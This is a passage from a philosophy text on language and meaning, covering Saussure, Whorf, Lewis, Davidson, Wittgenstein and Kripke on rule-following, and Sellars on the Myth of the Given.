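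Saussure says the same of sound. French speakers can pronounce *r* at the back of the mouth or with the tip of the tongue, or even like the *ch* in the German *Bach*, and the word stays the same. German speakers cannot exchange *r* and *ch*, because the difference distinguishes words in German. So on his view, neither thought nor sound has units of its own, and a language creates both sets together. He compares thought and sound to the two sides of a sheet of paper, because nobody can cut one side without cutting the other.

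What a word contributes therefore depends on the other words around it, and Saussure calls this contribution its value. To know what a five-franc coin is worth, someone must know what it will buy, such as bread, and how it compares with other coins. The French *mouton* can mean "sheep", but English speakers call the meat "mutton", so "sheep" covers less than *mouton* does. French speakers use *louer* for both letting and renting a house, while German speakers use *vermieten* for letting and *mieten* for renting. English speakers use Nadia's word "late" for both an overdue friend and an hour near midnight, while French speakers say *en retard* of the friend and *tard* of the hour.

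Saussure argues that if words stood for concepts people already had, every word would have an exact equivalent in every other language. Many words have none, so he concludes that there were no such concepts. But people who shared all their concepts might still name different ones, or use one name for two. French speakers use *louer* for both renting and renting out, but they know whether they are paying the rent or collecting it. Saussure's examples show that vocabularies group things differently, but not that French speakers were unable to distinguish landlords from tenants until they had words for them.

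Saussure claims that a language contains only differences, "without positive terms". On this view, a concept is defined only by how it differs from neighbouring concepts. He limits the claim to sounds and ideas considered separately, and regards the pairing of a sound with an idea as something positive. Even so, differences seem too little to fix what a word means. Suppose we know only that "early", "on time" and "late" exclude one another and that "on time" lies in the middle. The same description fits "cold", "warm" and "hot". A larger network of contrasts would rule out more alternatives, but anyone who interprets language models in Saussure's terms needs to know whether it could rule out enough. Saussure compares a word to a coin, which has its value partly because it can be exchanged for bread. A word is exchanged for an idea instead, but Saussure also denies that there are distinct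 ideas before language exists.

### Whorf on the agreement to cut nature up

Whorf (1940), in *Science and Linguistics*, criticised what he called natural logic, the common assumption that people first form thoughts and then choose words to express them. He held that the world reaches us in "a kaleidoscopic flux of impressions", which we organise largely through our native language. In his view, speakers of a language share an unstated agreement to divide nature in a certain way, and they cannot talk at all without keeping to it. He concluded that two observers with the same physical evidence will not arrive at the same picture of the universe unless their languages are similar or can be "calibrated".

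Whorf thought that anyone who tried to define "event" or "thing" by looking at nature would end up relying on the grammar of her own language. English has nouns for brief events, such as "lightning", "spark" and "spasm", and verbs for lasting states, such as "persist" and "dwell", so how long something lasts does not determine whether English uses a noun or a verb for it. In Hopi, he reported, the words for lightning and flame have to be verbs because those events are brief, and in Nootka, a language of Vancouver Island, people say something like "a house occurs". He also reported that Hopi speakers say they left on the fifth day, rather than that they stayed five days, and he took this as one sign that Hopi has no notion of time as a measurable quantity. Later linguists have disputed some of his reports, especially those about Hopi time.

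Even if Whorf's reports are accurate, they support a weaker conclusion than his. He says that Hopi has a single noun for everything that flies except birds, so speakers use it for insects, aeroplanes and aviators. This causes no difficulty, he adds, because the situation makes clear which is meant. But the situation can help only if people can already tell an insect from an aviator. His example of an imaginary race who see only blue raises a similar doubt. He says they would have no word for blue because they had never seen anything to contrast with it. They lack the experience of another colour, and a larger vocabulary would not give them that. Experiments, such as those on colour and number words, are needed to find out whether speakers of different languages also perceive or remember things differently.

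### Lewis on the given and its interpretation

Lewis kept the division between raw experience and what the mind adds, but he gave raw experience a larger role. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis (1883—1964)*, the "conceptualistic pragmatism" of his *Mind and the World-Order* (1929) makes empirical knowledge depend on a sensuous given. When Nadia looks at the wall, something is present to her that she did not make up. She interprets it by selecting from it, relating it to other things and bringing it under a category such as "clock". *The Given* (2013) explains that nobody can therefore describe the given without interpreting it, even as "a round white patch". Lewis did not think this was a reason to deny that the given exists.

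Interpreting the given commits a person to predictions. *Sellars's Core Critique of C. I. Lewis* explains that Lewis analysed a belief about an object into an endless set of conditional predictions about experience. If Nadia believes there is a clock on the wall, she must expect that it would look larger if she walked towards it and feel like glass if she touched it. Lewis thought that a supposed concept with no such consequences was only a "verbalism". His theory can therefore explain some errors. If Nadia's hand met bare plaster, she would have to withdraw her interpretation. Saussure's shapeless mass could not reveal such an error, because it lacks the definite character that Lewis's given has, even though nobody can put that character into words.

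Scholars disagree about whether Lewis also used the given to justify beliefs. Carl Sachs thinks its basic role was to give concepts content. Klemick answers that Lewis wanted it for justification too, because he held that beliefs supported only by one another would not even be probable. On either reading, it is hard to see how an experience that nobody has described could confirm a prediction. Nadia predicts that she will feel glass, but recognising what she feels as glass already involves interpreting it, and she could be wrong. Sellars, who took Lewis's course at Harvard, later denied that merely responding to red things could give the word "red" its meaning.

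### What the picture explains

The vocabularies of different languages match much less well than we might expect if words were labels for objects that everyone can already pick out. The mismatches are less surprising if words mark boundaries in something continuous, because speakers could draw those boundaries in many places.

The picture also helps with a problem for Russell, which is that seeing a brown table does not settle which of its features "brown" names. Saussure can say that other words help to settle it, since "brown" is an alternative to "red" and "grey" but not to "dark". Nobody needs to be aware of brownness separately before learning the word. The picture is also attractive for lateness, since a child could not first find lateness in her experience and then wait to hear its name.

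### Davidson against scheme and content

Davidson (1974) argues in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that this view rests on a confused division between a conceptual scheme and the neutral content it organises. He associates schemes with languages, so that people whose languages can be translated into each other share a scheme. A radically different scheme would then need a language that we could not translate. He observes that Whorf, who thinks Hopi is too alien to be calibrated with English, uses English to explain what Hopi sentences mean.

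If we could not translate a language, we would need some other reason to count it as a language. Suppose a speaker of Saturnian, which we can translate, tells us that he is translating Plutonian, which we cannot. Davidson argues that we would then have to wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly. A defender of conceptual schemes might instead propose that something is a language if it organises experience, or if it fits experience.

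Against the first proposal, Davidson points out that organising a closet means arranging the things in it. Someone told to organise the closet itself, but not the shoes and shirts, would not know what to do. So if a language organises experience, experience must already have parts, such as losing a button, feeling warm or hearing an oboe. But we pick out these parts by familiar principles, so a language that organised them would be very like ours. It would also have to deal with knives, railroads and mountains as well as sensations.

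The claim that a language fits experience is about whole sentences rather than words. A theory might fit all the evidence available today and still be false, so Davidson considers one that fits all possible sensory evidence, past, present and future. He argues that saying a theory fits the evidence in this sense is just saying that it is true. "My skin is warm" is true if and only if my skin is warm, and saying that the sentence also fits an experience adds nothing. An alternative scheme would then be a language that is largely true but that we could not translate.

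He next asks whether we understand truth apart from translation. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski had required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for each of its sentences, a statement of the form

s is true if and only if p,

where p is the sentence s itself or a translation of it into the language of the theory. For Portuguese, a theory in English should tell us that "Tomás está atrasado" is true if and only if Tomas is late. Davidson thinks that this requirement expresses our best understanding of how we use the concept of truth, and it relies on translation. He concludes that we have no way to make sense of a language that is true but untranslatable.

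That leaves languages we can translate only in part. To interpret strangers, we have to work out what they mean and what they believe at the same time. If a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail by and calls it a yawl, we will probably decide that he uses "yawl" differently, not that he has misjudged the position of a mast. We can make such decisions only if we assume that he is right about most things. When a disagreement remains, no general principle forces us to say that he has different concepts rather than different beliefs. Davidson argues that if it makes no sense to say that schemes differ, it also makes no sense to say that everyone shares one.

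### Dividing and sorting

Davidson points out that a closet must contain things before anyone can organise it. This counts against the view that language sorts experience, but dividing need not be sorting. A baker who cuts biscuits from a sheet of dough is not arranging biscuits that were already there. Davidson lists "divide up" among the ways of organising and gives no separate argument against it. James and Saussure can accept his point about the closet, because both described something more like cutting dough.

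If experience were as uniform as dough, nothing in it would make one division more useful than another, and there would be no reason to mention experience. The range of colours is a better comparison. James notes that people can place a tint in a graded series. Such a series has an order, though it may have no natural boundaries, and speakers of two languages could divide it in different places. Undivided experience might have this much structure before anyone has words for it.

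Davidson could accept this and point out that the order of the colours gives us a common system for comparing the two vocabularies. We could use it to explain to speakers of one language where speakers of the other draw their boundaries. This removes the threat of a scheme we could never understand, but it does not show that the vocabularies divide the colours the same way.

Saussure's examples also do not require total failures of translation. Davidson allows that one language may have a simple word with no equivalent in another, and that we can explain the gap because we can translate so much else. *Louer* is such a word. Davidson is right that there is often no sharp line between a difference in concepts and a difference in beliefs, but some cases are clear. *Louer* marks a difference in concepts, since it would be very odd to say that the French hold a false belief about rent.

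The argument against total failure of translation is also weaker than it looks. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel objected that there may be things we could never understand. For example, a community whose members never developed beyond the mental age of nine could not translate a physics lecture, but the lecturer would still be speaking a language. Davidson's use of Tarski shows that we need translation to state the conditions under which a foreign sentence is true, but not that the sentence can be true only if we are able to translate it.

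So Davidson has good reason to reject a completely neutral content, but not to reject the more modest idea that people divide a continuous range in different ways. He says that giving up the division between scheme and world restores our "unmediated touch with the familiar objects" that make our opinions true or false. This does not mean he agrees with Russell or Fodor, since he also thinks that a creature must interpret others' speech to think.

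Saussure's claim that nothing is distinct before language is much harder to defend. It is most plausible for constellations, whose stars belong together mainly because people have grouped them, and for tenancies, which depend on agreements. It is least plausible for Tomas. If he walked past Nadia's window, he would move as a whole while the street behind him stayed still, so by James's own law he would stand out from the street whether or not she had a word for him.

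## Wittgenstein on naming, expecting and following a rule

Suppose Tomas does stand out from the street before Nadia has any word for him, and a friend points at him and says "Tomas". Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that Nadia needs a good deal more than this to learn his name. Wittgenstein was an Austrian philosopher who taught at Cambridge, and the book came out two years after his death. It consists of short numbered remarks, which scholars cite with the sign §. Many are exchanges with an imagined opponent, who often defends views that Wittgenstein had held in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921).

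### Pointing at two nuts

In his *Confessions*, Augustine recalls learning to speak by watching his elders. They named a thing and moved towards it, and their faces and gestures showed which thing they meant. In time he used the same sounds to express his own desires. Wittgenstein finds in this passage a picture of language in which words name objects and sentences combine the names (§1). This picture leads easily to the idea that a word's meaning is the object it stands for. He responds by describing a shopkeeper who is handed a slip marked "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens the drawer marked "apples", looks up "red" on a chart of colour samples, and recites the numbers up to five, taking out an apple of that colour at each number. The three words have different uses, and we can describe the whole sale without asking which object "five" stands for.

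People's names fit Augustine's picture better, but Wittgenstein still separates a name's meaning from its bearer. When a man dies, his name keeps its meaning, since otherwise nobody could use it to say that he was dead (§40). Wittgenstein proposes that for a large class of cases, though not for all, the meaning of a word is its use in the language (§43).

Suppose someone points at two nuts and says, "That is called 'two'" (§28). The definition is perfectly exact, but a learner might think that "two" is the name of this group of nuts. Similarly, a learner could mistake a person's name for the name of a colour, a race or a point of the compass. Saying "This *number* is called 'two'" would help only a learner who already understood "number". On Wittgenstein's view, pointing explains a word to people who already know what kind of job the word does (§30). Someone can learn the use of a chess piece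 from "This is the king" only if he already knows what a piece in a game is. He need not have learned any rules in words, since he might have picked up simpler board games by watching (§31).

Wittgenstein's opponent replies that the learner only has to guess whether the speaker is pointing to the shape, the colour or the number (§33). Wittgenstein asks what pointing to the colour consists in. People sometimes cover the outline with a hand, or stare and try to remember where they saw that blue before, but no single thing happens every time. Even if a teacher always followed the outline of a circle with his eyes and had a certain feeling as he said "circle", a pupil could see the movement, share the feeling and still use the word for something else (§34). What the teacher meant depends on what comes before and after the pointing, including how people use the word.

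Wittgenstein concludes that Augustine describes the child as if it had arrived in a strange country and already had a language, only not the one spoken there (§32). Fodor, who believed that children have an unlearned language of thought, quoted this remark in 1975 and replied that Augustine was right. But the difficulty about the nuts also applies to Fodor's inner symbols, because an inner act of pointing would be as ambiguous as an outer one.

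The argument shows that being aware of a thing while hearing a sound does not settle what the sound means, but not that only language can settle it. In Wittgenstein's examples, training, natural reactions and familiarity with games help to settle the meaning, and some of these do not need words. A child who naturally took new words to stand for whole bodies would usually be right about "Tomas". But her tendency explains only what she will guess. The guess can be right or wrong only if people already use the name in a particular way.

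### The diary and the beetle

Russell thought that we are directly aware of our own sensations. If awareness alone could give a word its meaning, it should do so most easily for a sensation. Wittgenstein therefore imagines a private language for inner experience (§243). *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* (2012) explains that this language refers to what only the speaker can know, so nobody else could understand it. A diary in code would not be private in this way, because somebody might break the code. The ordinary word "pain" is not private either, because people in pain groan and wince, and children learn the word in connection with this behaviour.

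In §258 Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary about a certain sensation, writing "S" in a calendar each time he has it. He cannot define "S" in other words, so he concentrates on the sensation as he writes, as if pointing to it inwardly. This is supposed to ensure that he will use "S" correctly in future. But he has no standard by which a later use could be incorrect. He says that whatever seems right to him will be right, and "that only means that here we can't talk about 'right'".

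Wittgenstein compares the diarist's appeal to his memory of the sensation to checking a remembered train time by picturing a page of the timetable (§265). The picture can confirm the time only if its own accuracy could be tested. Otherwise the traveller is like a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. In 1954 the British philosopher A. J. Ayer objected that every check ends with someone trusting what he recognises. Even a traveller who consults the printed timetable has to recognise the figures on it. If Wittgenstein's complaint were only that the diarist cannot verify his memory, Ayer's objection would succeed, because the complaint would count against public words too.

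A better version of the argument draws on the earlier example of the two nuts. Suppose the first sensation was sharp, unpleasant and in the left knee. Concentrating on it does not settle which of these features a later sensation must share to count as S again, so there is nothing yet for the diarist to remember correctly. He might have settled habits of sorting his sensations, but then we would need to know why a departure from the habit would be a mistake rather than a new habit. The same question arises about words for public things.

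Wittgenstein also describes how "S" could acquire a use (§270). The diarist discovers that whenever he has the sensation, a gauge shows that his blood pressure has risen, so he can report the rise without the gauge. It then makes no difference whether he has identified the sensation correctly, as long as he is right about his blood pressure.

The beetle in the box (§293) concerns people who say they know what pain is only from their own case. Wittgenstein imagines that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone claims to know what a beetle is by looking at their own. The boxes might contain different things, constantly changing things, or nothing at all. If these people still have a use for the word "beetle", Wittgenstein says, they are not using it to name the thing in the box.

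Wittgenstein argues that if "pain" named a sensation in the way that "slab" names a slab, the sensation would be irrelevant to how people use the word. It would be like a beetle shut in a box, which has no effects that others can notice. But pain makes people cry out and hold the place that hurts, and it obviously matters to how they use the word, so "pain" must not name a sensation in that way. Readers sometimes miss the "if" and take him to deny that people have sensations.

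The example is a problem for anyone who thinks that felt character gives public words their meaning. Nadia and Tomas might have different feelings when they say "late" and still mean the same thing. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality can reply that they are talking about thoughts, not words. They would then need to explain how a feeling could make some later applications of a thought right and others wrong, which the diarist could not explain about "S".

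### How an expectation fits what has not happened

At six o'clock Nadia expected Tomas to ring. The call she expected did not exist, yet she could have said exactly what would fulfil her expectation. Wittgenstein discusses such cases in §§428–465, where he remarks that a wish seems already to know what would satisfy it, even when the thing is not there (§437). Crane (2013), in *Wittgenstein and Intentionality*, suggests that this puzzles us because we assume that a thought must stand in a relation to whatever it represents. But Wittgenstein says that looking for a man, unlike hanging him, does not require him to be there (§462).

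One solution is to provide a substitute for the missing event, a shadow that exists whether or not the event occurs. The *Tractatus* contains a sophisticated version of this. P. M. S. Hacker, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a long commentary on the *Investigations*, explains its appeal. His *Intentionality and the Harmony between Thought and Reality* presents three claims that seem irresistible but hard to combine. If Nadia thinks that Tomas is late and she is right, what she thinks is what is the case. If she is wrong, what she thinks is not the case. She thinks the same thing either way. In the *Tractatus*, what she thinks is a possible state of affairs, which may or may not be actual. Her thought can represent this possibility because the two share a form, as a score shares a structure with the music. The theory also required every possibility to be built from simple, everlasting objects,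 and Wittgenstein later abandoned it.

Wittgenstein's later objection to shadows uses a gunshot (§442). Someone sees a man aiming a gun and expects a bang, and Wittgenstein asks whether the bang was already in the expectation in some way. Acero and Villanueva (2012) point out in *Wittgenstein y la intencionalidad de lo mental* that if it was, and the shot is quieter than expected, we would have to ask whether the bang in the expectation was louder. That question is absurd, because the person was waiting for a real noise and had no noise in his mind to compare it with.

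A mental picture does not help either. If Nadia pictures Tomas holding a phone, the picture fits a man who has just rung his sister as well as it fits a man about to ring Nadia. Something must make it a picture of the call she expects. Another picture would raise the same problem, and if something other than a picture can make the connection, her expectation might have concerned the call without any picture. Moreover, she expects a call from Tomas himself. Wittgenstein says we seem to have caught reality in our net (§428), and Schulte stresses in *The Harmony Chapter* that we seem to have caught the object itself, not a substitute.

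Wittgenstein then compares waiting for someone with that person's arrival (§444). The one who waits walks up and down and looks at the clock. When the visitor arrives, a door opens and someone walks in. These events have nothing in common. But the person waiting may say "I expect he'll come in", and the words "he'll come in" also describe the arrival. So it is in language, Wittgenstein concludes, that an expectation and its fulfilment "make contact" (§445). An earlier manuscript puts the idea as a rule about signs, which for expectations would be

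the expectation that p = the expectation that the fact that p would fulfil.

"The expectation that Tomas will ring" and "the expectation that would be fulfilled by his ringing" describe the same expectation, just as Hacker says that "vixen" and "female fox" are two ways of referring to one animal. Husserl thought that an act of recognition joined an empty thought to its object, but Wittgenstein's rule requires no such act. The rule also holds if Tomas never rings, because his ringing is still what was expected and did not happen.

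### Crane's objection and Hacker's defence

Crane accepts the rule but denies that it solves the problem. In *Wittgenstein on intentionality and mental representation*, another version of the same paper, he concludes that such remarks offer "no solution whatsoever". His main example is his own expectation that the postman will bring his mail. If, unknown to him, the postman on Tuesdays is Mr Smith, the local parson, then the parson's appearance with a mailbag surprises him but fulfils his expectation. Someone who didn't know that the parson was a postman could understand the word "expectation" perfectly well without knowing that this event would fulfil Crane's expectation. Crane concludes that the relation between an expectation and its fulfilment involves more than grammar, Wittgenstein's term for the rules for using words. He proposes that an expectation has a content, which represents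 whatever would fulfil it, but he admits that "representation" may be just another word for intentionality.

In his 2011 reply to the first version of Crane's paper, Hacker argues that Wittgenstein's puzzle was about what we can tell from an expectation before anything happens. We can tell that the postman's bringing the mail would fulfil this expectation, but we can tell nothing about the parson, so his arrival does not raise the puzzle. Wittgenstein knew about such cases and wrote of someone who obeys the order "Leave the room" by jumping out of the window. This counts as obeying because jumping out of the window is one way to leave a room, a fact that is not part of the order. Acero and Villanueva likewise say that a person can give an order without knowing every way to carry it out.

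Hacker is right about the parson. The parson's delivery fulfils the expectation because he is a postman, and given this fact, the rule explains the rest. By the same rule, if Nadia expects Tomas to ring, his ringing will fulfil her expectation. But the rule does not explain what makes her state an expectation that Tomas will ring, rather than that somebody will. We can likewise know that vixens are female foxes without knowing whether the animal in the garden is a vixen. Crane's objection is justified if we apply it to the question of what makes Nadia's state an expectation about Tomas, though calling the state a representation does not answer that question either.

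Hacker also says that the intentionality of thought is parasitic on that of language. The rule does not support so strong a claim. It concerns the words we use to report expectations, and we use the same words to report that a dog expects its owner to come home. The person making the report needs language, but it does not follow that the dog does.

He has separate arguments that thoughts are not representations. One is that people can misinterpret a representation but not their own thoughts. Another is that a representation needs a medium, such as ink or sound, whereas thoughts are "all message and no medium". These are good objections to the idea that Nadia inspects an inner picture to find out what she is thinking, but they are much weaker against Fodor, whose inner symbols need no reader and have the brain as their medium.

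Wittgenstein's remarks suggest where to look for an answer to the remaining question. In §430 a speaker complains that a ruler held against an object is dead by itself and can't do what a thought can. Schulte argues that the speaker is right about the ruler but wrong about the thought, which is just as dead by itself. A ruler measures length when people use it according to shared conventions, and Schulte thinks a thought also gets its life from use by creatures with a language. But if use gives a sign its meaning, some uses must be correct and others incorrect, and it is surprisingly hard to say what makes them so.

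### The pupil who adds two

In §185 Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to write series of numbers in response to orders such as "add 2". His teacher has tested him only up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue adding 2 beyond that, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher tells him to look at how he began. He replies that he is going on in the same way and thought this was what he was meant to do. Perhaps he naturally understands the order as "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000 ...". Wittgenstein compares him to someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

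The teacher may say that she meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000. But she probably did not think of that step when she gave the order, and she certainly did not think of every step, because there are infinitely many. Wittgenstein does not deny that she meant it, but he compares her claim to have known it already to a claim that she would have jumped in if the pupil had fallen into the water (§187). The mistake is to imagine that her mind somehow took all the steps in advance.

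The teacher might give the pupil another rule, such as "always write the next number but one". But if he misunderstood "add 2", he could misunderstand this in a similar way. Wittgenstein says that any interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets" (§198). This leads to the paradox in §201. If we can interpret a rule so that any given action agrees with it, we can also interpret it so that the action conflicts with it, and then no action either follows the rule or breaks it.

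### Kripke's sceptic

The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned this paradox into a challenge about meaning in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that Nadia adds the lengths of two phone calls, 68 minutes and 57 minutes, and gets 125. Suppose also that she has never before added a number as large as 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

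x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

If she meant quus, she ought now to answer 5. All her previous answers fit both functions. The sceptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus, not whether her arithmetic is right. He allows her to cite anything in her history, behaviour or mind.

She might say that she learned a method of putting two heaps together and counting the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the original heaps had 57 or more things in it, in which case the answer is 5. She might mention a feeling or an image that accompanied her earlier sums, but neither would determine what she should do with 68 and 57, any more than the diarist's sensation determined how he should use "S".

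A more promising answer is that Nadia was always disposed to say 125. Kripke raises three objections. Her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. She is also disposed to make certain mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit, which does not show that she means a function other than addition. Finally, a disposition determines what she *would* say, whereas the sceptic asked what she *should* say. Fodor and others answer the first two objections by idealising, as scientists do when they ignore friction. But we need to know which idealisation is right. If Nadia's ideal self is the one who never makes a mistake in addition, we have assumed that she means addition. The same problem arose with the frog and the bee, where the mistake was to misidentify an insect.

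Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no such fact exists and asks instead when people are entitled to say that someone means addition, and what use it is to say so. If we consider Nadia alone, we can say only that she gives whatever answer she is inclined to give. In a community, a teacher says that a child has learned to add once the child's answers agree with the teacher's often enough. A grocer relies on customers to add as he does. If Nadia kept answering 5, other people would correct her and eventually stop treating her as someone who means addition. Kripke claims that the practice of attributing meanings depends on people agreeing in their answers, and that nothing deeper explains why they agree. He does not claim that 125 is right because most people say it.

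Simon Blackburn, a British philosopher, objected that the sceptic's question also applies to the whole community. Everyone's past sums fit both addition and some variant of quus that differs from addition only for numbers nobody has yet added. If one person's inclinations do not settle what she means, it is hard to see how the inclinations of many people could. Kripke can reply that he never offered the community as the missing fact. But then nothing about Nadia or anyone else makes it true that she means addition, and we would have to say the same about "late" and every other word, which is very hard to accept.

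### Grasping a rule without interpreting it

In 1984 Gordon Baker and Hacker, and separately John McDowell, objected that Kripke had neglected the rest of §201. Wittgenstein goes on to say that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding, because "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". People show this grasp in actual cases, in what they call following the rule and going against it. He suggests using "interpretation" only for replacing one expression of a rule with another. For example, "count the two heaps together" interprets "add". Someone may need a further interpretation to understand it, but at some point people must act without one. A traveller follows a signpost because people have trained her to react to signposts in this way, and because there is a regular custom of using them (§198). Brandom later used this regress of interpretations to argue that explicit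 rules depend on norms already implicit in practice.

On this reading, the sceptic is looking for something in Nadia's mind that would require her to answer 125, apart from anything she had learned to do. He is right that there is no such thing, but wrong to conclude that she did not mean addition. She learned to add, she usually adds correctly, and she rechecks her work when she finds a mistake. The pupil is wrong because the order "add 2" has an established use, in which 1002 comes after 1000. If other people regularly used those words as he does, they would be following a different rule, and 1004 would be correct for them.

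This reading does not deduce the meaning of "plus" from facts that don't involve meaning, so in a way it simply insists on what the sceptic doubted, as a critic may complain. Anyone who wants such a deduction will still need a theory like Fodor's or Millikan's. But the sceptic reached his conclusion by assuming that grasping a rule always requires interpreting something, and we have no good reason to accept that. This reading also fits the text better than Kripke's, because in §201 Wittgenstein calls the paradox a misunderstanding and does not accept its conclusion.

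Both readings leave it unclear whether following a rule takes more than one person. Wittgenstein says that it is impossible for only one man to have followed a rule, and only once (§199), but this does not clearly rule out one man following a rule many times. He also says that nobody can follow a rule "privately", because then thinking that one was following it would be the same as following it (§202). Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher and former student of Wittgenstein, thought that other people were necessary. Baker and Hacker thought that a castaway could follow rules if he had a regular technique that other people could in principle learn. Their view seems more plausible. A castaway who counts the days by cutting notches in a post may realise that he slept through a whole day and add the missing notch. His count was wrong because he had missed a day, not because it now seems wrong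 to him.

### What a speaker has to do

A person who means something by a word must therefore take part in a practice in which some uses of the word are mistakes and it makes sense to correct them. Other people usually do the correcting, at least while she is learning. Wittgenstein describes a teacher who influences a pupil by expressions of agreement, rejection and encouragement (§208). The pupil must be able to respond by trying again. If he only went quiet whenever the teacher frowned, he would change what he did without learning that he had made a mistake.

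Wittgenstein imagines people who seem to speak, but whose sounds have no regular connection with their actions (§207). If we gag one of them, his actions become confused, but Wittgenstein says there is still not enough regularity for us to call the sounds language. Hacker (2015), in *Forms of Life*, describes this as an anthropological conception of language, in contrast to the earlier idea of a language as a calculus of meanings. If this conception is right, we should judge whether a language model means anything by its words by looking at how it uses them and responds to correction, as well as at the sentences it produces.

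This is a condition on speaking and following rules, and it is less clear that it applies to every state that can be right or wrong. When Nadia sees a distant man as shorter than he is, her visual system makes an error that nobody taught it to avoid, and she may go on seeing him that way after someone corrects her. Burge could therefore accept most of what Wittgenstein says about rules and still hold that perception has its own standard of accuracy. Nadia's use of the word "late", by contrast, changes when she is corrected. When Tomas rings at seven by her clock, he reminds her that it is only six in Lisbon and that he is on time. She admits that he was not late, and next time she will allow for the hour.

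## Sellars on the Given and on thought modelled on speech

Nadia could withdraw her claim that Tomas was late because she had learned how people use the word "late". Russell would say that she also needed a direct awareness, which nobody had taught her, of things like colours, sounds and her own feelings. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars attacks this idea, which he calls the Myth of the Given, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). The Given is supposed to be awareness that could justify a belief, or settle what a word means, for someone who had not yet learned any concepts. Sellars accepts that people can see that something is so without inferring it, as Nadia does when she looks up and sees that it is twenty past six. But he argues that she could not see this, or even that the clock is white, without having learned a good deal first.

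### Three claims about sensing

Sellars starts with the theory that people directly sense private items called sense data, such as a red patch in the visual field. Its defenders wanted these sensings to be the foundation of all knowledge about the world. But on their account people sense particular items, whereas what people know are facts, such as the fact that a patch is red. To connect the two, they had to say that anyone who senses a red patch thereby knows that it is red. Sellars argues (§6) that this commits them to three claims that cannot all be true:

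1. If someone senses a red patch, she knows without inference that it is red.
2. Nobody has to learn how to sense red patches.
3. People do have to learn how to know facts of the form "x is red".

If the first two claims are true, a newborn baby who senses red already knows that something is red, and the third is false. A defender could say that people learn to sense, but then sensing would have little to do with tickles, itches and afterimages, which the theory treats as typical examples. A defender could also say that babies know from birth which things are red, but most empiricists thought that sorting things into kinds takes learning. Sellars gives up the claim that sensing is knowing, so a baby can have a sensation of red and know nothing about it. Such a sensation may be necessary for seeing that a tie is red, but having it is not the same as seeing this.

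Sellars also explains why the rejected claim seemed attractive (§7). People sometimes seem to see a red triangle when nothing red or triangular is there, and scientists explain this by supposing that the same sensation can occur with or without the object. Philosophers, meanwhile, wanted a kind of knowledge that could not be mistaken. It makes no sense to call a sensation such as a tickle either true or false, but sensations seemed ideal to these philosophers because they could not be false.

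Vinci (2017), in *The Missing Argument in Sellars's Case against Classical Sense Datum Theory*, complains that Sellars gives no argument at this stage for the claim that knowing facts takes learning, and merely reports that most empirically minded philosophers believe it. Someone who thinks that people are directly aware of facts could reject this claim without contradiction, and Vinci has to reconstruct Sellars's answer with the help of an earlier paper. Vinci seems right about the three claims taken alone. They show that a certain combination of views is inconsistent, but the argument that people must learn to see that something is red has to come from the rest of the essay.

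### A tie that looks green

A defender of the Given might retreat from facts about things to facts about how things look. Nadia could be wrong that a tie is green, but she could hardly be wrong that it looks green to her. Perhaps, then, people first learn how things look and only later work out what colours things have. Sellars replies with a story about John, who works in a necktie shop (§14). John has learned the colour words in the usual way, but has never seen anything in unusual light. Then he installs electric lighting in the shop. He offers a customer, Jim, a tie he takes to be green, and Jim takes him outside, where they both see that it is blue. John suggests that electricity changes the colour of ties, but Jim thinks that would be a very odd kind of change.

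The next time someone asks about the tie in the shop, John stops himself from saying that it is green. He says that it is blue, but he is inferring this, not reporting what he sees. The only way he can yet report what he sees is to say that it is as though he were seeing a green tie. Later he learns to say "It looks green". According to Sellars, to say that John *sees* that the tie is green is to attribute to his experience the claim that the tie is green, and to endorse that claim. To say that the tie *looks* green to him is to attribute the same claim without endorsing it (§16). Sellars denies that John has discovered a new and safer kind of fact by learning to talk this way.

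This explains why a tie can look red to someone without looking any particular shade of red (§17). People often make unspecific claims, as when someone believes an obelisk is tall without believing it is any particular number of feet tall. The lack of a particular shade would be puzzling if looking red were a simple feature of the situation. The same account explains why people feel safe in saying how things look, since they have withheld the part of the claim that could turn out wrong.

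John could not have withheld the claim that the tie was green if he had been unable to make it, so "looks green" presupposes "is green". It is true that

x is red if and only if x would look red to standard observers in standard conditions,

and this may seem to define being red in terms of looking red. But Sellars points out that standard conditions are simply the ones in which things look to have the colours they do have (§18). To understand "green", then, John must know something about when he can tell a thing's colour by looking at it.

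The story shows that people could not begin with the concept of looking green, but not that nothing looked green to John before he had the concept. Sellars accepts that John's experience in the shop was just like an experience of seeing a green tie. He divides this experience into a claim, which John needed concepts to make, and a sensation. A defender of phenomenal intentionality could accept everything that happens in the shop and reply that the sensation was already about something green. Sellars needs a more general view of what awareness is to answer this.

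### What psychological nominalism says

Sellars calls this view psychological nominalism. He holds that all awareness of sorts, resemblances and facts, and "all awareness even of particulars", is "a linguistic affair" (§29). He adds that learning a language does not presuppose any such awareness, not even of the sorts and resemblances in one's own experience.

Sellars presents this as a small change to the philosophy of David Hume. Hume and his predecessors John Locke and George Berkeley disagreed about how people form general ideas, such as the idea of colour. But according to Sellars, all three took for granted that anyone who has a sensation of crimson is aware of that exact shade as a kind of thing that could occur again. If people instead came to associate the word "red" directly with red objects, without first noticing that the objects are red or that they resemble one another, they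 would need no such awareness before they had words. Sellars thinks this association is far too crude to fully explain even the simplest concept, but that it points in the right direction.

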